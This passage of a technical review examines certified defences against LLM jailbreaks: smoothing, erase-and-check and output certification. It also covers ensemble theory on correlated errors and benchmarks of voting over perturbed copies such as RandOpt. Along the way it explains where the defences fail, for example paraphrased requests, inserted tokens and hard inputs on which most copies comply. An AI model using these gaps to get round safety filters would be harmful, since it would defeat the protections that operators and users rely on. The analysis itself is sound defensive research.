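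Ordinary models handle such fragments badly, so Cheng and colleagues first fine-tune the model on safety prompts with tokens missing. They call this step noise-augmented alignment tuning.

Suppose the user's text has n tokens, each copy shows k of them, and an attacker replaces r. Some copies will happen to show none of the replaced tokens. Those copies are identical to what they were before the attack, so their votes cannot change. Their share is given by a hypergeometric count:

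ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

In the worst case, every copy that shows a replaced token switches sides. Refusal therefore still wins if its original share of the votes was greater than ½ + (1 − ρ). For example, if the text has 50 tokens, each copy shows five and the attacker replaces two, then ρ is 0.81, and the certificate holds if a little over 69% of the copies originally refused. The argument does not depend on how the attacker chose the tokens or how the model works.

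The paper's proof reaches the same condition, expressed as a vote margin greater than 2(1 − ρ). But the theorem and the algorithm require only a margin greater than 1 − 2ρ, a weaker condition that does not follow from the proof. This matters a lot when each copy shows 70% of the tokens, the setting Cheng and colleagues prefer, because a single replaced token then appears in 70% of the copies. If that token triggered compliance, a possibility they discuss, the vote would flip even if every copy had refused before. The table compares the certified radii they report with the largest radii their proof can support.

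| Tokens shown | Reported median radius, in tokens | Largest radius the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

MMLU's multiple-choice questions have four options each, so 34.2% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An operator could avoid this low accuracy by using the sparse copies only to decide whether to refuse, then answering accepted requests from the full prompt. The certificate for refusals would still hold, but a model that sees a tenth of each request might refuse many harmless ones.

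The count also compares two prompts position by position, so it covers tokens that an attacker replaces in place, but GCG normally adds tokens. One extra token at the start of a prompt shifts all the others, so nearly every position counts as changed.

The measured drops in attack success are large and do not depend on the theorem. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 70% of the tokens visible, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The rates for TAP and AutoDAN, two attacks that write more natural prompts, fell from 68.9% to 0.8% and from 72.1% to 1.5%, respectively. The comparison does not include the fine-tuned model without voting, so part of the drop may come from fine-tuning rather than the vote. The comparison with SmoothLLM is also unreliable, because SmoothLLM's certified accuracy against GCG is 4.2% in the text and 62.1% in the table.

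Certification is expensive. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 partial views to derive their bounds, and the full set of certificates took about 450 GPU-hours.

### Synonyms and pictures

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar count to certify against word replacements. It swaps random words for synonyms, discards the variants that fall outside the largest group of similar meanings, and takes a vote among the rest. The margin must be greater than 2γ(1 − ρ). This condition has the correct factor of two but adds a new term, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how reliably the synonyms preserve the meaning. A smaller γ gives a larger certified radius, but that radius is valid only if the model really is that stable under changes that nobody has tested.

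Synonyms also cause a difficulty for the counting argument, which relies on a hidden token having no effect on a copy. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so an attacker's word can still influence copies in which it does not appear.

Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 variants per input. They report average certified radii of 1.58 words for judging sentiment, 3.51 for sorting news by topic and 1.16 for mathematics problems. These radii are small, and the tasks have little to do with jailbreaks.

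The certificates from Seferis and colleagues cover changes to the picture, but they no longer apply if an attacker changes even one word of the accompanying request. Using a hundred noisy pictures instead of ten thousand roughly halves the certified radius.

Their assumption that the judge errs equally often in both directions also makes it possible to correct for its errors. If the error rate is e and the judge labels a share q of the replies harmless, the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). With 80% of replies labelled harmless and a 10% error rate, the true share is 87.5%. Seferis and colleagues consider how to choose a suitable noise distribution for text an open problem.

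### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gets a much firmer guarantee by not using a majority vote. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the system removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, 21 texts in all, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any.

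If an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the 21 texts is the original request. The system therefore catches the attacked prompt whenever the filter would have caught the original. A majority vote over the same texts would not guarantee this, because the filter might pass the other 20.

The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. With DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained on other AdvBench requests, it was 100% on 120 test requests. Without erasures, the DistilBERT filter missed every harmful request once GCG had added 12 tokens. With erasures, the Llama 2 and DistilBERT versions correctly passed about 97% and 98% of harmless prompts, respectively.

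The guarantee covers only added tokens, and it requires many more checks when the attacker can put them anywhere. For a 100-token prompt, the system has to check about 1,800 shortened versions of it to rule out one inserted block of up to 20 tokens. Ruling out just three added tokens in arbitrary positions takes about 167,000 checks. More checks also mean more false alarms, since a single mistaken flag rejects the prompt. Kumar and colleagues found that checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught more than 90% of GCG suffixes, but this faster procedure has no guarantee.

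### Paraphrases and new requests

None of these guarantees covers a thorough paraphrase. Erasing tokens from a reworded request does not restore the original wording, and a rewrite can replace far more tokens than any of the certificates allow. SmoothLLM's certificate holds only if changing characters breaks the attack, but a fluent request is still readable with a few typos, so there may be no useful value of k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR's prompts need a higher k than GCG's for the same ε.

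The certificates for tokens and pictures protect a refusal only if the system refuses the original request, so they do not help with a wholly new harmful request that the system accepts. Erase-and-check's 92% figure was likewise measured on the requests in AdvBench. If the filter misses some other kind of harmful request, an attacker can get it through without adding a suffix.

A guarantee can cover every possible prompt if it limits the output instead of the change to the input. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) do this in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* for chatbots with a narrow subject, such as medical questions. They train a small guide model only on text about that subject. The main model generates a reply, and the guide calculates the reply's probability without access to the prompt. The system accepts the reply only if its probability under the main model is at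 most 2^(kL) times its probability under the guide, where L is the reply's length in tokens and k is now a threshold that the operator sets. After T rejected replies, the system declines to answer.

For any prompt whatsoever, the probability of a particular reply is then at most

2^(kL) · T · (the guide's probability for that reply).

Suppose an off-topic reply has ten tokens and the guide gives each token a probability of 1%. With k = 2 and T = 1, no prompt can make the system produce that reply with a probability above about 10⁻¹⁴. Rewording the prompt doesn't change this bound, because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input.

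This limit applies to each reply separately. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that there are far too many forbidden replies to add it up over all of them, so they estimate the worst case from a test set of off-topic text. The method also offers little to a general-purpose assistant, since a guide trained on everything would assign quite high probability to many harmful replies. Dangerous advice within the permitted subject could pass for the same reason.

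### What would carry over to internal noise

The proof behind Certified Semantic Smoothing works because some copies never receive the attacker's tokens. With Gaussian noise in the weights or activations, every copy processes the whole prompt, so ρ is zero and the certificate covers no changes. The proof does apply to one kind of internal perturbation, a random mask that prevents every layer from using certain tokens. Cheng and colleagues hide tokens this way. A mask in only some of the layers would let information about the hidden tokens through.

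Erase-and-check needs one of the prompts it checks to be the original request, and noise inside the model cannot recover that request from a prompt an attacker has altered. But a vote over perturbed copies of the model could serve as the safety filter, and Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers random filters as well as deterministic ones. The certified detection rate would be the rate at which the perturbed copies flag harmful requests with no adversarial text added, so internal noise would improve the certificate only if it made the copies better at recognising such requests.

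The correction for judge errors by Seferis and colleagues applies wherever the noise is added, because it concerns only the step from replies to votes. The output limit of Emde and colleagues would also apply to perturbed copies. If every reply from ten copies had to pass the guide's check, the probability that the system returned a particular reply would be at most ten times the limit for one copy. Voting would not strengthen this protection, which would come from the guide.

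Only the second half of SmoothLLM's calculation applies to internal noise. If an operator draws fresh noise for each copy, and each copy resists a given prompt with probability α, the binomial formula gives the probability that the vote resists it. The first half obtains α by counting altered characters in a suffix, which does not work for internal noise. The operator has to measure α for each prompt instead, and cannot do this in advance for prompts an attacker has not yet written.

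Adding copies can make the vote more or less resistant, depending on α. When α is 60%, a vote of ten copies resists 83% of the time and a vote of a hundred resists 98%. If an attacker finds a prompt that lowers α to 40%, a vote of ten resists only 37% of the time and a vote of a hundred less than 3%.

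## Ensemble theory and records of shared failure: why similar copies err together

A vote amplifies whatever most copies tend to do with a given prompt. Whether that makes the system more reliable depends on how the copies' failures are spread over prompts. Statisticians and software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed.

### Condorcet's arithmetic

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the founding result of ensemble theory in 1785. As *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) states it, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict if jurors decide independently and each is right with the same probability above one half.

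Take five copies that are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

The total is 94.2%, so the vote cuts the failure rate from 20% to 5.8%.

That figure assumes that the copies err independently. If all five copies fail on the same fifth of the questions, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single copy. If each copy fails on a different fifth, no question has more than one wrong vote and the majority is always right. Individual accuracy is the same in these two sets as in the independent one, so an operator can't tell which set is in use by measuring it.

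### Inputs of unequal difficulty

Copies can fail together without influencing each other, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked this out in 1985 for software, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee gave each input x its own failure probability θ(x), the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Even if the versions fail independently on each particular input, the chance that two of them fail together on a random input is

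(average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose that 95% of inputs are easy, with each copy failing 20% of the time, and 5% are hard, with each copy failing 60% of the time. A single copy then fails on 22% of inputs overall. The table shows the effect of voting.

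| Copies voting | Failure on easy inputs | Failure on hard inputs | Failure overall | Share of failures that are on hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 22% | 14% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 68% | 8.9% | 38% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 75% | 4.9% | 77% |
| 19 | 0.2% | 81% | 4.2% | 96% |
| 101 | Almost 0 | 98% | 4.9% | Almost all |

With 11 copies, overall failure falls from 22% to 4.9%, while failure on the hard inputs rises from 60% to 75%. Condorcet's arithmetic, applied to the 22% average, would give an overall failure rate of only 1.9%. If the hard 5% are disguised harmful requests and an attacker can find them, the attacker will send those instead of average inputs. The third column is then the relevant one, and there every added pair of copies raises the failure rate.

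A routine check of the copies would also miss the problem. The hard inputs in this example are so rare that the correlation between two copies' errors is only 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors.

Past 19 copies even the average gets worse, since there is almost nothing left to gain on the easy inputs. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derive a formula for the best number of votes in this two-level case, and for these numbers it gives just under 20. (Their theorem on when accuracy rises and then falls would wrongly predict steady improvement here, because its proof has an inequality the wrong way round.)

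They also observed the pattern in a real model, GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They asked it the same multiple-choice questions up to 1,000 times, with ordinary sampling as the only noise. On 500 fact-checking questions, the accuracy of the majority answer first rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. It rose on the easier questions, where the right answer was the model's most common one, and fell on the harder ones, where it wasn't. On one of the hard questions, GPT-3.5 chose the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large enough vote is almost certain to be wrong, while a single call is right about a third of the time.

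*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports figures consistent with this pattern. Voting over repeated samples raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 74.2% to 80.8%. On harder competition problems, voting raised accuracy only from 11.7% for a single attempt to 12.5%.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the software engineers' hopes directly. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to one specification for a missile-defence problem, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. These were far more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently, a hypothesis Knight and Leveson rejected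 at the 99% confidence level. Perturbed copies of a model share nearly everything, whereas these programmers had worked apart and shared little beyond the specification and a similar education.

### How much a vote can lose

A majority can do worse than its average member, but only up to a point. Let W be the share of copies that err on a randomly chosen input. The average of W over all inputs is the average copy's error rate. The majority can err only where W is at least one half. If that happens on a share m of inputs, those inputs alone contribute at least m/2 to the average of W, so

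majority error ≤ 2 × average copy's error.

*Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives this proof, and *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) traces the bound to a paper from 1998. The majority's error rate comes close to the bound only when almost all the copies' errors fall on inputs where just over half of them fail. For example, if exactly 51 of 101 copies fail on a tenth of the inputs and none fail on the rest, the average copy errs 5.05% of the time and the majority errs 10% of the time.

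Theisen and colleagues consider such cases pathological and the bound almost always uninformative in practice. They replace it with a condition called competence. Roughly, an ensemble is competent if narrow wins for the right answer are at least as common as equally narrow defeats. The majority vote of a competent ensemble is never less accurate than its average member. The condition held in all their tests, which included image classifiers and fine-tuned text classifiers.

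Competence guarantees little about rare failures, though, because it is a condition on all inputs taken together. The 11 copies in the table satisfy it, but their majority vote still fails more often than a single copy on every hard input. The factor of two is also limited, because it caps the overall error at twice the average, while the failure rate on a small group of inputs can still reach 100%.

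Theisen and colleagues' second result, which is more useful to an operator, limits the fraction of errors that voting can remove. For a competent ensemble, that fraction is at most the rate at which two random copies disagree divided by the average copy's error rate. If copies err on 20% of inputs and two of them disagree on only 4%, the ratio is 0.2, so voting can remove at most a fifth of the errors, leaving an error rate of at least 16%. Counting disagreements requires no answer key, so an operator with even a rough idea of the error rate can tell in advance whether a vote is worth running.

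Voting is guaranteed to help more when disagreement is high. With two possible answers, the fraction of errors it removes is at least the ratio of disagreement to average error, minus one, so a ratio of 1.5 guarantees that voting removes at least half the errors. In experiments, Theisen and colleagues found that voting helped less with models large enough to fit their training data perfectly than with smaller ones, except when the models were decision trees.

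Seldin also proves that the majority's error is at most four times the chance that two randomly drawn copies both err on the same input. For many independent copies with 20% error, this bound is 4 × 0.04 = 16%, compared with 40% from the simple bound. For identical copies it is 80%, which is useless. Eckhardt and Lee calculated this chance of a joint error, and their result implies that the bound weakens as difficulty varies more across inputs.

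### The floor under the error

If errors are correlated, adding copies eventually stops helping. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate where. They consider true-or-false questions and give copy j a hidden score

Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ,

where U is a bell-curve random number shared by all copies and ξⱼ is one that belongs to copy j alone. The copy errs when its score falls below a threshold, set so that each copy errs with probability ε. The latent correlation ρ runs from 0, for independent copies, to 1, for identical ones.

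U plays the part of the input's difficulty. Once its value is fixed, the copies err independently, so a very large vote is wrong exactly when that value gives each copy more than a 50% chance of erring. This happens when U is below Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ, where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, as in the smoothing theorem. The error of an unlimited number of copies is therefore

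Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ).

Turkmen and colleagues prove that, in this symmetric model, no other way of combining the answers beats the majority vote, so changing the voting rule cannot get below the floor. They also estimate ρ for 12 language models on 8,366 medical statements and for others on film reviews. The table applies their estimates to copies that each err 20% of the time.

| Latent correlation | Where Turkmen and colleagues measured it | Lowest error any number of copies can reach |
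|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Medical statements, models from different families (0.4 to 0.5) | 10.5% |
| 0.55 | Medical statements, average over all pairs | 12.8% |
| 0.75 | Medical statements, models from the same family (0.7 to 0.8) | 16.6% |
| 0.90 | Film reviews, average over all pairs | 18.8% |

Their improvement in practice was about as small as this suggests. The best single model erred on 16.9% of the medical statements, and a carefully chosen group of five erred on 16.3%.

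The formula probably underestimates the rate of rare failures. In a bell-curve model with ρ fixed below 1, the chance that a second copy fails, given that the first has, falls towards zero as failures become rarer. Turkmen and colleagues found that the bell-curve model reproduces how often several language models are wrong together on medical statements, where individual models err between 17% and 34% of the time. That fit doesn't justify applying the model to a jailbreak that appears in one prompt in a million. A small group of inputs on which nearly every copy fails would barely change the estimate of ρ, but the vote's failure rate could not fall much below that group's share of all inputs.

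### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the broadest measurement of shared errors. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on the second, where it would give 13%.

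The outcome of a vote depends on how often models give the same wrong answer, as well as how often they err. The right answer can win with a fifth of the votes if the wrong votes are spread over nine options, but it needs more than half if they all go to one option.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others, rather than from shared training, and a comparison with random choice doesn't account for that. The cause makes no difference to a vote, but it matters for predicting what perturbed copies will do, since an option that misleads separately trained models will presumably mislead copies of one model too.

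*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent test of an actual vote. It tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

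Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models with an average accuracy of 74.6%, and majority voting removed well over a third of the average model's errors. They conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who can just use Gemini, because the group mixed strong and weak models and the weak ones outvoted the best. Copies made with the same small amount of noise should be much closer in quality, so they should lose less accuracy this way, but voting would still not correct the wrong answers they share.

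In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about pictures. Across questions, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 for models in the same family and 0.53 for models in different families. From the full set of correlations, Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in the main test, the best model was right and the majority was wrong.

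A standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which Bugaud also uses, converts n voters with correlation r into an equivalent number of independent voters. At the within-family correlation of 0.67, fifty voters are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But the formula is only a guide to averages. It gives a high value of 7.6 for the 11 copies in the worked case, even though voting makes those copies worse on the hard inputs.

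Bugaud's remedy is to let each family vote internally and then give it one vote in the final count. This recovered 26 percentage points on the questions where a wrong majority had outvoted the best model, but lost 1.5 points on the much larger group where the majority and the best model had both been right. Perturbed copies all belong to one family, so under this rule the final count would contain only one vote.

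Shared errors also affect the judges that turn replies into votes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges of whether an answer is correct. The best reached 89.6%, and at that level a majority of three added only 0.06 percentage points, less than the statistical uncertainty. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrate models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks it as correct. The same problem is likely when the base model judges its own perturbed copies, probably in a stronger form.

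### What this implies for copies of one model

None of these studies perturbed the weights or activations of a language model. The closest case in the data of Kim and colleagues is a pair of Llama models, one of which extends the other's model family to read images. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. These two still differ by a round of additional training, a larger change than a little random noise. However, shared ancestry isn't the only cause of such agreement. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on more than 99.8% of their shared errors.

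The best direct evidence on weight noise comes from image classifiers. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained from different random starting points with networks sampled around a single trained solution, for example by adding Gaussian noise to its weights. The separately trained networks made clearly different predictions, while those sampled around one solution predicted similarly even when their weights were far apart. Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of how different the voters are.

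A calculation shows why small noise should leave most errors in place. Suppose the base model chooses between two answers and scores one higher than the other by a gap m. Noise adds a normally distributed amount to the gap, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each copy then keeps the base model's answer with probability Φ(m/s), which is above one half however small the gap is. A large enough vote therefore returns the base model's answer on every input, including those where it is wrong.

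A fair test of voting over perturbed copies has to include the unperturbed model. If the base model is right 90% of the time and every gap is half as large as the noise, each copy keeps the base model's answer 69% of the time and is right only about 65% of the time. Voting brings accuracy back to 90%, which is 25 points better than the average copy but no better than running the base model once.

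The calculation assumes two options, a single decision and noise that shifts the scores symmetrically. The linear approximation of Dufour and colleagues supports the calculation for small noise and one token at a time, but over a long chain of reasoning a vote can reach an answer that the base model would not have given. Choosing the copies that score best on a test set also breaks the symmetry. Any real gain over the base model has to come from effects like these, and only benchmarks can measure it. Asymmetry may also do harm, since copies could comply with requests that the base model refuses if noise weakens refusals more than it strengthens them.

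More noise makes the copies differ more, but it also makes each of them less accurate. In an invented example using the formula of Turkmen and colleagues, mild noise gives copies that err 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.9, so the floor on the vote's error is 18.8%. If stronger noise cuts the correlation to 0.7 but raises each copy's error to 25%, the floor rises to 21%. If each copy's error rises only to 22%, the floor falls to 17.8%. A lower correlation is therefore not evidence of a better vote. Noise can reduce the correlation just by adding scattered errors, which the vote removes, while the shared errors remain.

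Researchers have measured that separately trained language models share many errors and that image classifiers sampled around one solution are similar. It is fairly safe to infer that slightly perturbed copies of one language model share even more errors. These correlations do not show how often all the copies fail on the same jailbreak, because researchers calculated them over ordinary exam questions, reviews and pictures. To find out, an operator would have to estimate θ for individual harmful prompts by running many copies on each one and recording the share that comply.

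## Benchmark experiments: does voting over perturbed copies raise accuracy?

On tasks with checkable answers, a vote over perturbed copies often beats the base model by a wide margin. Gan and Isola raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Over a long chain of reasoning, the copies tend to make mistakes at different steps, so the wrong votes are spread over different answers while the right votes all go to one. On a single decision, by contrast, a large vote over small, symmetric noise would only return the base model's answer.

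Researchers disagree about whether the noise has to be in the weights to have this effect. If voting over ordinary samples raises accuracy as much, perturbing the weights gives no extra protection against the base model's errors.

### RandOpt and the thicket hypothesis

Gan and Isola published their version of perturb-select-vote in March 2026 under the name RandOpt. It perturbs up to 5,000 copies of the model, each with a noise scale of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, and scores each copy on 200 training questions from one task. The best 50 copies then answer each test question by greedy decoding and vote. The search relies on random guessing, with no step that adjusts the weights towards better answers. Gan and Isola attribute its success to how common better models are near the trained weights. They argue that better weights are very rare around a small or untrained model, but that a large pretrained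 model sits in a "thicket" of nearby models, many of which are better than it at some task.

They support this with two measures. The density of good copies is the probability that a random copy beats the base model's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ stands for the base model's weights and ε for the noise. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, the share of copies that at least matched the base model on GSM8K rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%. These shares are less impressive than they sound, because noise that corrected as many answers as it spoiled would leave about half the copies at or above the base score.

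Few perturbed copies gain much accuracy, at least in a small model. In *Modular Norm RandOpt*, Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) scored 3,000 copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, perturbed at a noise scale of 0.0005, in each of three runs. On GSM8K, 22% of the copies gained at least one percentage point, but only 0.13%, or about four in 3,000, gained at least five.

The other measure, spectral discordance, describes specialisation. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks and computed

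D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks).

D is 0 if the same copies lead on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. D rose with model size, and Gan and Isola concluded that the copies are specialists. But D would also be close to 1 if luck determined each copy's rank on each task.

Testing the leading copies on new questions shows whether they are more accurate or were just lucky. Dufour and colleagues did this for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown. The best copy gained 11 points on the questions used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones. On new questions, top-scoring copies averaged 69.7%, random copies 69.4% and the base model 67.7%. Chance alone could produce an 11-point gain. If noise changes a fifth of 200 results, and each change is equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, a copy's gain has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the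 luckiest of 2,000 copies should gain about 11.

### Gains, and how much of them is formatting

Gan and Isola report that voting raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 20.2 points on Countdown, 13.1 on MATH-500 (competition problems), 6.7 on OlympiadBench (harder competition problems) and 6.6 on GSM8K. Accuracy also rose by 9.2 points on MBPP, where the model writes short Python programs, and by 15.8 on USPTO, where it sorts chemical reactions into ten classes. The gain was only 0.5 points on ROCStories, where the model puts the shuffled sentences of a story in order.

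Most of the accuracy gain comes from the vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports averages over 25 combinations of model and task. The base models score 41.9%, the best single copies 43.5% and the votes of 50 copies 56.3%. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, reach 47.7% and 48.8% with the same training computation, but they answer each question only once. When Gan and Isola also took a vote over 50 answers from the PPO and GRPO models, both rose from about 69% to about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. RandOpt scored 85.0%, so its lead shrank from about 16 points to about 6.

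Some of the gain comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. On GSM8K, a strict grader rejects a correct number if the model does not put it after the required marker. Gan and Isola broke down the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where the vote scored 86.7%. On 19.0% of the questions, the base model gave the right number in the wrong format, and the vote fixed the format. On another 12.3%, the base model's answer was wrong and the vote's was right. Formatting therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the questions the vote corrected.

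These figures imply that the base model scored about 56% under strict grading, but the main results list it at 79.8%. Voting therefore gains about 31 points over the first baseline and about 7 over the second. Even the 12.3% may not reflect new reasoning ability, since voting also corrects occasional mistakes on problems the model can usually solve.

### Taking the noise out of the weights

In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues reran RandOpt with the released code and confirmed the gains. They then restricted the noise to smaller and smaller parts of the model to find out what causes the gains.

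The experiments began with noise in single blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% without noise and 90.8% with a vote over copies with noise in all their weights. Noise in any one block recovered much of this gain, and later blocks worked best. Within the first block, noise in a single component, such as one weight matrix, recovered at least 85% of the gain.

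Next they perturbed only the logits. Each copy had its own random bonuses and penalties, which stayed the same for all questions. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt.

They also tested two simpler alternatives. The first, self-consistency, takes a majority vote over ordinary samples from the base model, here 50 samples at temperature 0.7, and needs no search or training questions. The second averages the weights of the selected copies into one model. The table gives the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct in per cent. Every vote has 50 voters, and the column headings give the number of copies tried before selection.

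| Task | Base model | Weight noise, 1,000 tried | Logit noise, 1,000 tried | Weight noise, 5,000 tried | Ordinary sampling, no selection | Averaged weights, 1,000 tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.8 (2,000 tried) | 90.7 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
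| MBPP | 64.3 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| ROCStories | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 31.9 |

On MATH-500, logit noise scored 81.3% and weight noise 74.7% with the same search budget. With five times the budget, weight noise reached 80.7%. Dufour and colleagues also compared the methods under Gan and Isola's original conditions, trying 5,000 copies for each method and limiting replies to 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048. There, logit noise scored 72.7% on MATH-500 and weight noise 70.0%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Across four models and seven tasks, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases, and each did better in three of the other six.

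The shorter limit also lowers the base model's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 51.0%. Some of the gain under the original conditions may therefore come from copies that happened to finish in time.

The results from ordinary sampling are the hardest to reconcile with the thicket hypothesis. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, sampling beat weight noise on three tasks and came within 0.4 points on two more, when weight noise had the smaller search budget. Gan and Isola's own vote over samples reached only 66.8% on Countdown with this model, compared with 85.0% for RandOpt. But Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% from sampling and 91.8% from weight noise under the original conditions, so the apparent advantage of weight noise on this task came from a weak baseline.

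Selection matters more with weaker models. Under the original conditions, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 24.9% on Countdown with sampling, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with logit noise. On MBPP, sampling cut the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 27.0% to 11.8%. A temperature of 0.7 was probably too high for these models. Using the test answers to choose the best temperature would have added up to 16.9 points.

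Averaging the weights of the 50 copies achieved almost nothing. This is expected if their noise is independent, because averaging 50 independent draws shrinks the noise about sevenfold and leaves a model close to the original. Averaging would have preserved a useful change that all the copies shared. Dufour and colleagues also found that the selected noise vectors were no more alike than random pairs.

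### Why the location of the noise hardly matters

Dufour and colleagues explain these results with the linear approximation that links weight noise to logit noise. Write ℓ(θ) for the logits that a model with weights θ gives for a particular text. Small noise σε then changes them to approximately

ℓ(θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + σJε,

where J is the table of derivatives, which records how much each logit moves when each weight changes slightly. If raising one weight by 0.001 adds 0.02 to the logit for "seven" and takes 0.01 from the logit for "eight", that change favours "seven" by 0.03. Noise in one block sets most of the entries in ε to zero, but the result is still a shift in the logits. The location of the noise affects only the size and pattern of the shift.

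The approximation holds reasonably well at the noise scale they used, but at twice that scale it predicts the new top token in only 75.9% of cases. J depends on the text, so weight noise can favour a token in one sentence and penalise it in the next, whereas logit noise always favours the same tokens. The similar scores suggest that the gains do not depend on this difference. Combining the two kinds of noise did not improve on the better one alone in nine of 12 combinations of model and task.

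Selection, however, works only when each copy keeps its own noise, as it does here with weight noise and logit noise. Ordinary sampling redraws its noise at every token, so the copies have no lasting differences to select between.

Once the voters have been chosen, the vote only finds their most common answer. Dufour and colleagues prove that K unselected copies return the most common answer with a probability of at least

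1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2),

where A is the number of different answers and γ is the vote margin. If copies answer the robe question with 3, 4 and 2 in the proportions 60%, 20% and 20%, a vote of 50 returns 3 at least 96% of the time. Selection changes these proportions, and Dufour and colleagues note that it can turn a right majority into a wrong one as well as the reverse.

### Higher averages with worse failures

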